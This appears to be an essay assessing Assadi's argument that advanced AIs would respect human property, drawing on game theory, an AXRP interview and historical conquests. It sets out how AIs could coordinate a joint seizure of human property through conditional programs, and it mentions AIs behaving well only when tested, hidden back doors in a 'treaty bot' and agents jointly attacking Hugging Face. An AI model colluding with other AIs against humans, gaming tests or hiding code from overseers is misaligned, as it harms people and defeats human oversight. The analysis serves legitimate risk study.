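Today's AIs are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. Assadi argues that these networks are opaque even to themselves, so an AI couldn't prove it will keep a promise by showing another AI its numbers. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* adds that for two networks to read each other, at least one must take in a network as large as itself, which is difficult because modern networks are usually far larger than their inputs. According to the paper, there was no known successful attempt to train general-purpose networks this way.

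Two AIs can check that their files are identical without understanding what the files contain. They could also run copies of each other to see how they behave, but this is less reliable, because an AI that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test. An AI that can't tell a test from a real interaction has a reason to behave well in both, as Conitzer and Oesterheld point out.

Opacity is therefore a bigger obstacle for AIs from different developers than for copies of one model. A bloc of copies seems easier to form than the agreement Yudkowsky describes among 20 superintelligences with different goals. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face together in July 2026 were all ones OpenAI was testing.

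AIs that couldn't read each other might jointly design another AI to make sure they all keep an agreement, which Assadi calls a "treaty bot". He notes that one party might hide a back door in it, and that less skilled parties might not be able to inspect it. Humans would probably be the least skilled party, so a treaty bot that AIs could trust might be useless to us. In a version Yudkowsky describes, the staple AI hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design. The checker can see that this superintelligence would divide the universe between the two AIs, but the humans can't.

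### When AIs can switch together

These tools could remove one of the main things that protect humans in Assadi's argument, which is that no AI wants to be the only one to attack. Suppose an AI that joins a seizure of human property gains 1 if most other AIs join too, but suffers a punishment worth 9 if they don't. Staying out is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that most others join, then joining is worth

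*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9,

so an AI should join only if *p* is above 90%. An AI that is 80% sure of the others stays out, and humans may be safe even though every AI would gain from a joint seizure.

Suppose each AI can submit a program that joins the seizure only if most of the other programs will too. The AI can't end up attacking alone, so it has nothing to lose by submitting the program, and if they all do, the seizure goes ahead. The programs could also bind the AIs never to rob one another, which would remove each AI's fear of being robbed next.

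The same tools could protect humans if the programs punished any AI that robbed a human. In the earlier example with two strong players and a weak one, programs could enforce either convention, but the strong players earn more if they share the weak player's goods. AIs that cared only about their own payoffs would therefore have some reason to choose the program that excludes humans.

Assadi replies that AIs will probably coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. Even fully rational agents may hide what they know or be unable to make binding commitments. He argues that AIs will have reason to respect property as long as they have to predict one another from past behaviour. This is a good reply to the claim that all AIs will act as one. But to rob humans, AIs would need to solve only two coordination problems. They would have to get enough AIs to join and limit the robbery to humans.

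### Ants, ice cream and Amazon

AIs might settle on a convention that lets only agents skilled enough to take part in their most advanced agreements own property. People treat animals somewhat like this. Assadi answered this concern in his interview with Filan, AXRP episode 48, using an example from Katja Grace. Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, but we can't explain the job or the wage to them. AIs will be able to talk to humans, so he doesn't expect them to treat us like ants.

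Filan wasn't convinced, because future AIs may organise themselves in ways we can't understand, just as ants can't understand a company. Assadi replied that this is already true among people. A man selling ice cream on the beach may not understand how Amazon works, but Amazon doesn't take his property. In Assadi's view, people can take part at whatever level they understand, as long as everyone started out under the same law.

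The ice cream seller shows that a large gap in skill needn't lead to theft. But police, courts and other voters protect him, and Amazon has no army. A company that could defeat the state and still left him alone would be better evidence. The ant example is also inconclusive. If we could communicate with ants, we could hire them to clean pipes, but once machines could do that work, communication wouldn't give us a reason to spare an anthill on a building site. This matters because Assadi's argument is supposed to show that people would be safe even if nobody needed their work.

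A line based on skill might still be hard to hold. If AIs have many levels of ability, those just above the line have to worry that it will move up. Filan thought it unlikely that exactly one leap in coordination remained, so even AIs that had made the next leap might fear another. This is the same fear of being next discussed in the previous section, and the argument is again weaker if some AIs know they can keep up.

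### A line between AIs and humans

Giving rights to all AIs and no humans avoids this problem, because everyone knows which group they belong to and an AI that becomes obsolete is still an AI. Assadi's reply about useless owners therefore doesn't work here.

Human conventions that exclude some people have lasted a long time. In the American South, white people had fairly secure property for generations while the law treated most Black people as property. White people who supported slavery didn't have to fear being enslaved next, because the rule was based on race. A powerful group can rewrite property law in its own favour if its members can easily tell who belongs.

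But an obvious division between groups doesn't always determine who sides with whom. In the Second World War, Germany allied with Japan against Britain, a much closer neighbour. AIs could likewise divide by developer, country or goal, and each side might have human allies. Assadi points out that most ways of dividing the world don't lead to war, and that wars rarely aim at extermination. He doesn't see why AIs would unite against humans instead of forming mixed coalitions. He also sees no sign that current AIs have an especially alien culture, and says that the values of most leading models are closer to his own than the average person's are. But he allows that an "AI nationalist" ideology could arise.

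Organisations that mix humans and AIs would make it more expensive for AIs to exclude humans. Suppose an AI earns 10 a year, a fifth of it from firms that depend on human staff. If seizing humans' property broke up these firms, the AI would lose 2 a year, so it would not do this for a gain of 1 a year. But this protection would weaken as AIs took over the humans' jobs.

Assadi thinks humans could make the line between themselves and AIs more obvious by denying AIs rights. Slave revolts have led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French. This seems a strong argument for giving AIs some legal standing, because a law that makes every AI someone's property gives them all the same grievance. But legal standing wouldn't remove the line, since a law about AI wages would still have to define who counts as an AI.

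### What happened when unequal societies met

Assadi also argues that conquerors rarely take everything, even from much less advanced societies. His accounts of these conquests are brief, and he says he isn't an expert on the American one, so they are better as illustrations than as proof.

He says some royal houses that ruled in India before the British arrived kept their lands under British rule until 1948. In the AXRP interview, he added that the Mongols planned to kill the people of China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. The Mongols behaved like the AI in Thompson's model that taxes people because it earns more that way. In both cases the conquered people were useful to the conquerors and could negotiate or at least follow orders, so neither case shows what would have happened to people who had nothing to offer.

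Assadi thinks Tasmania is the most plausible case in which conquerors benefited from total expropriation. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. By his account, its people had much simpler technology than the Europeans who arrived around 1800, and no government that could negotiate for them. The Europeans killed many of them and deported the survivors. He concludes that AIs would be most dangerous if a separate, very powerful AI society suddenly met ours. He thinks we would be more like the ice cream seller if AIs developed gradually under human law.

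The removal of the Cherokees fits this conclusion less well. Assadi says that President Jefferson encouraged them to take up modern farming, which needed less land, so that the United States could acquire the rest. The Cherokees took up this farming, adopted a government similar to the American one, and had treaties with the United States. But white settlers kept invading their land, the government lacked the means to stop them, and President Jackson broke the treaties and forced the Cherokees to move west. The Cherokees lost their land even though contact had been gradual and the two sides could negotiate and had legal agreements.

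Assadi argues that Jackson's policy was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars against them became more costly. But these tribes were excluded just as the Cherokees were, and the settlers had little reason to think that the government would take their farms next. Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers economically rational, wasn't very reassuring either. In the AXRP interview, he described it as a partly forced sale that might have left the tribes with about a tenth of their land.
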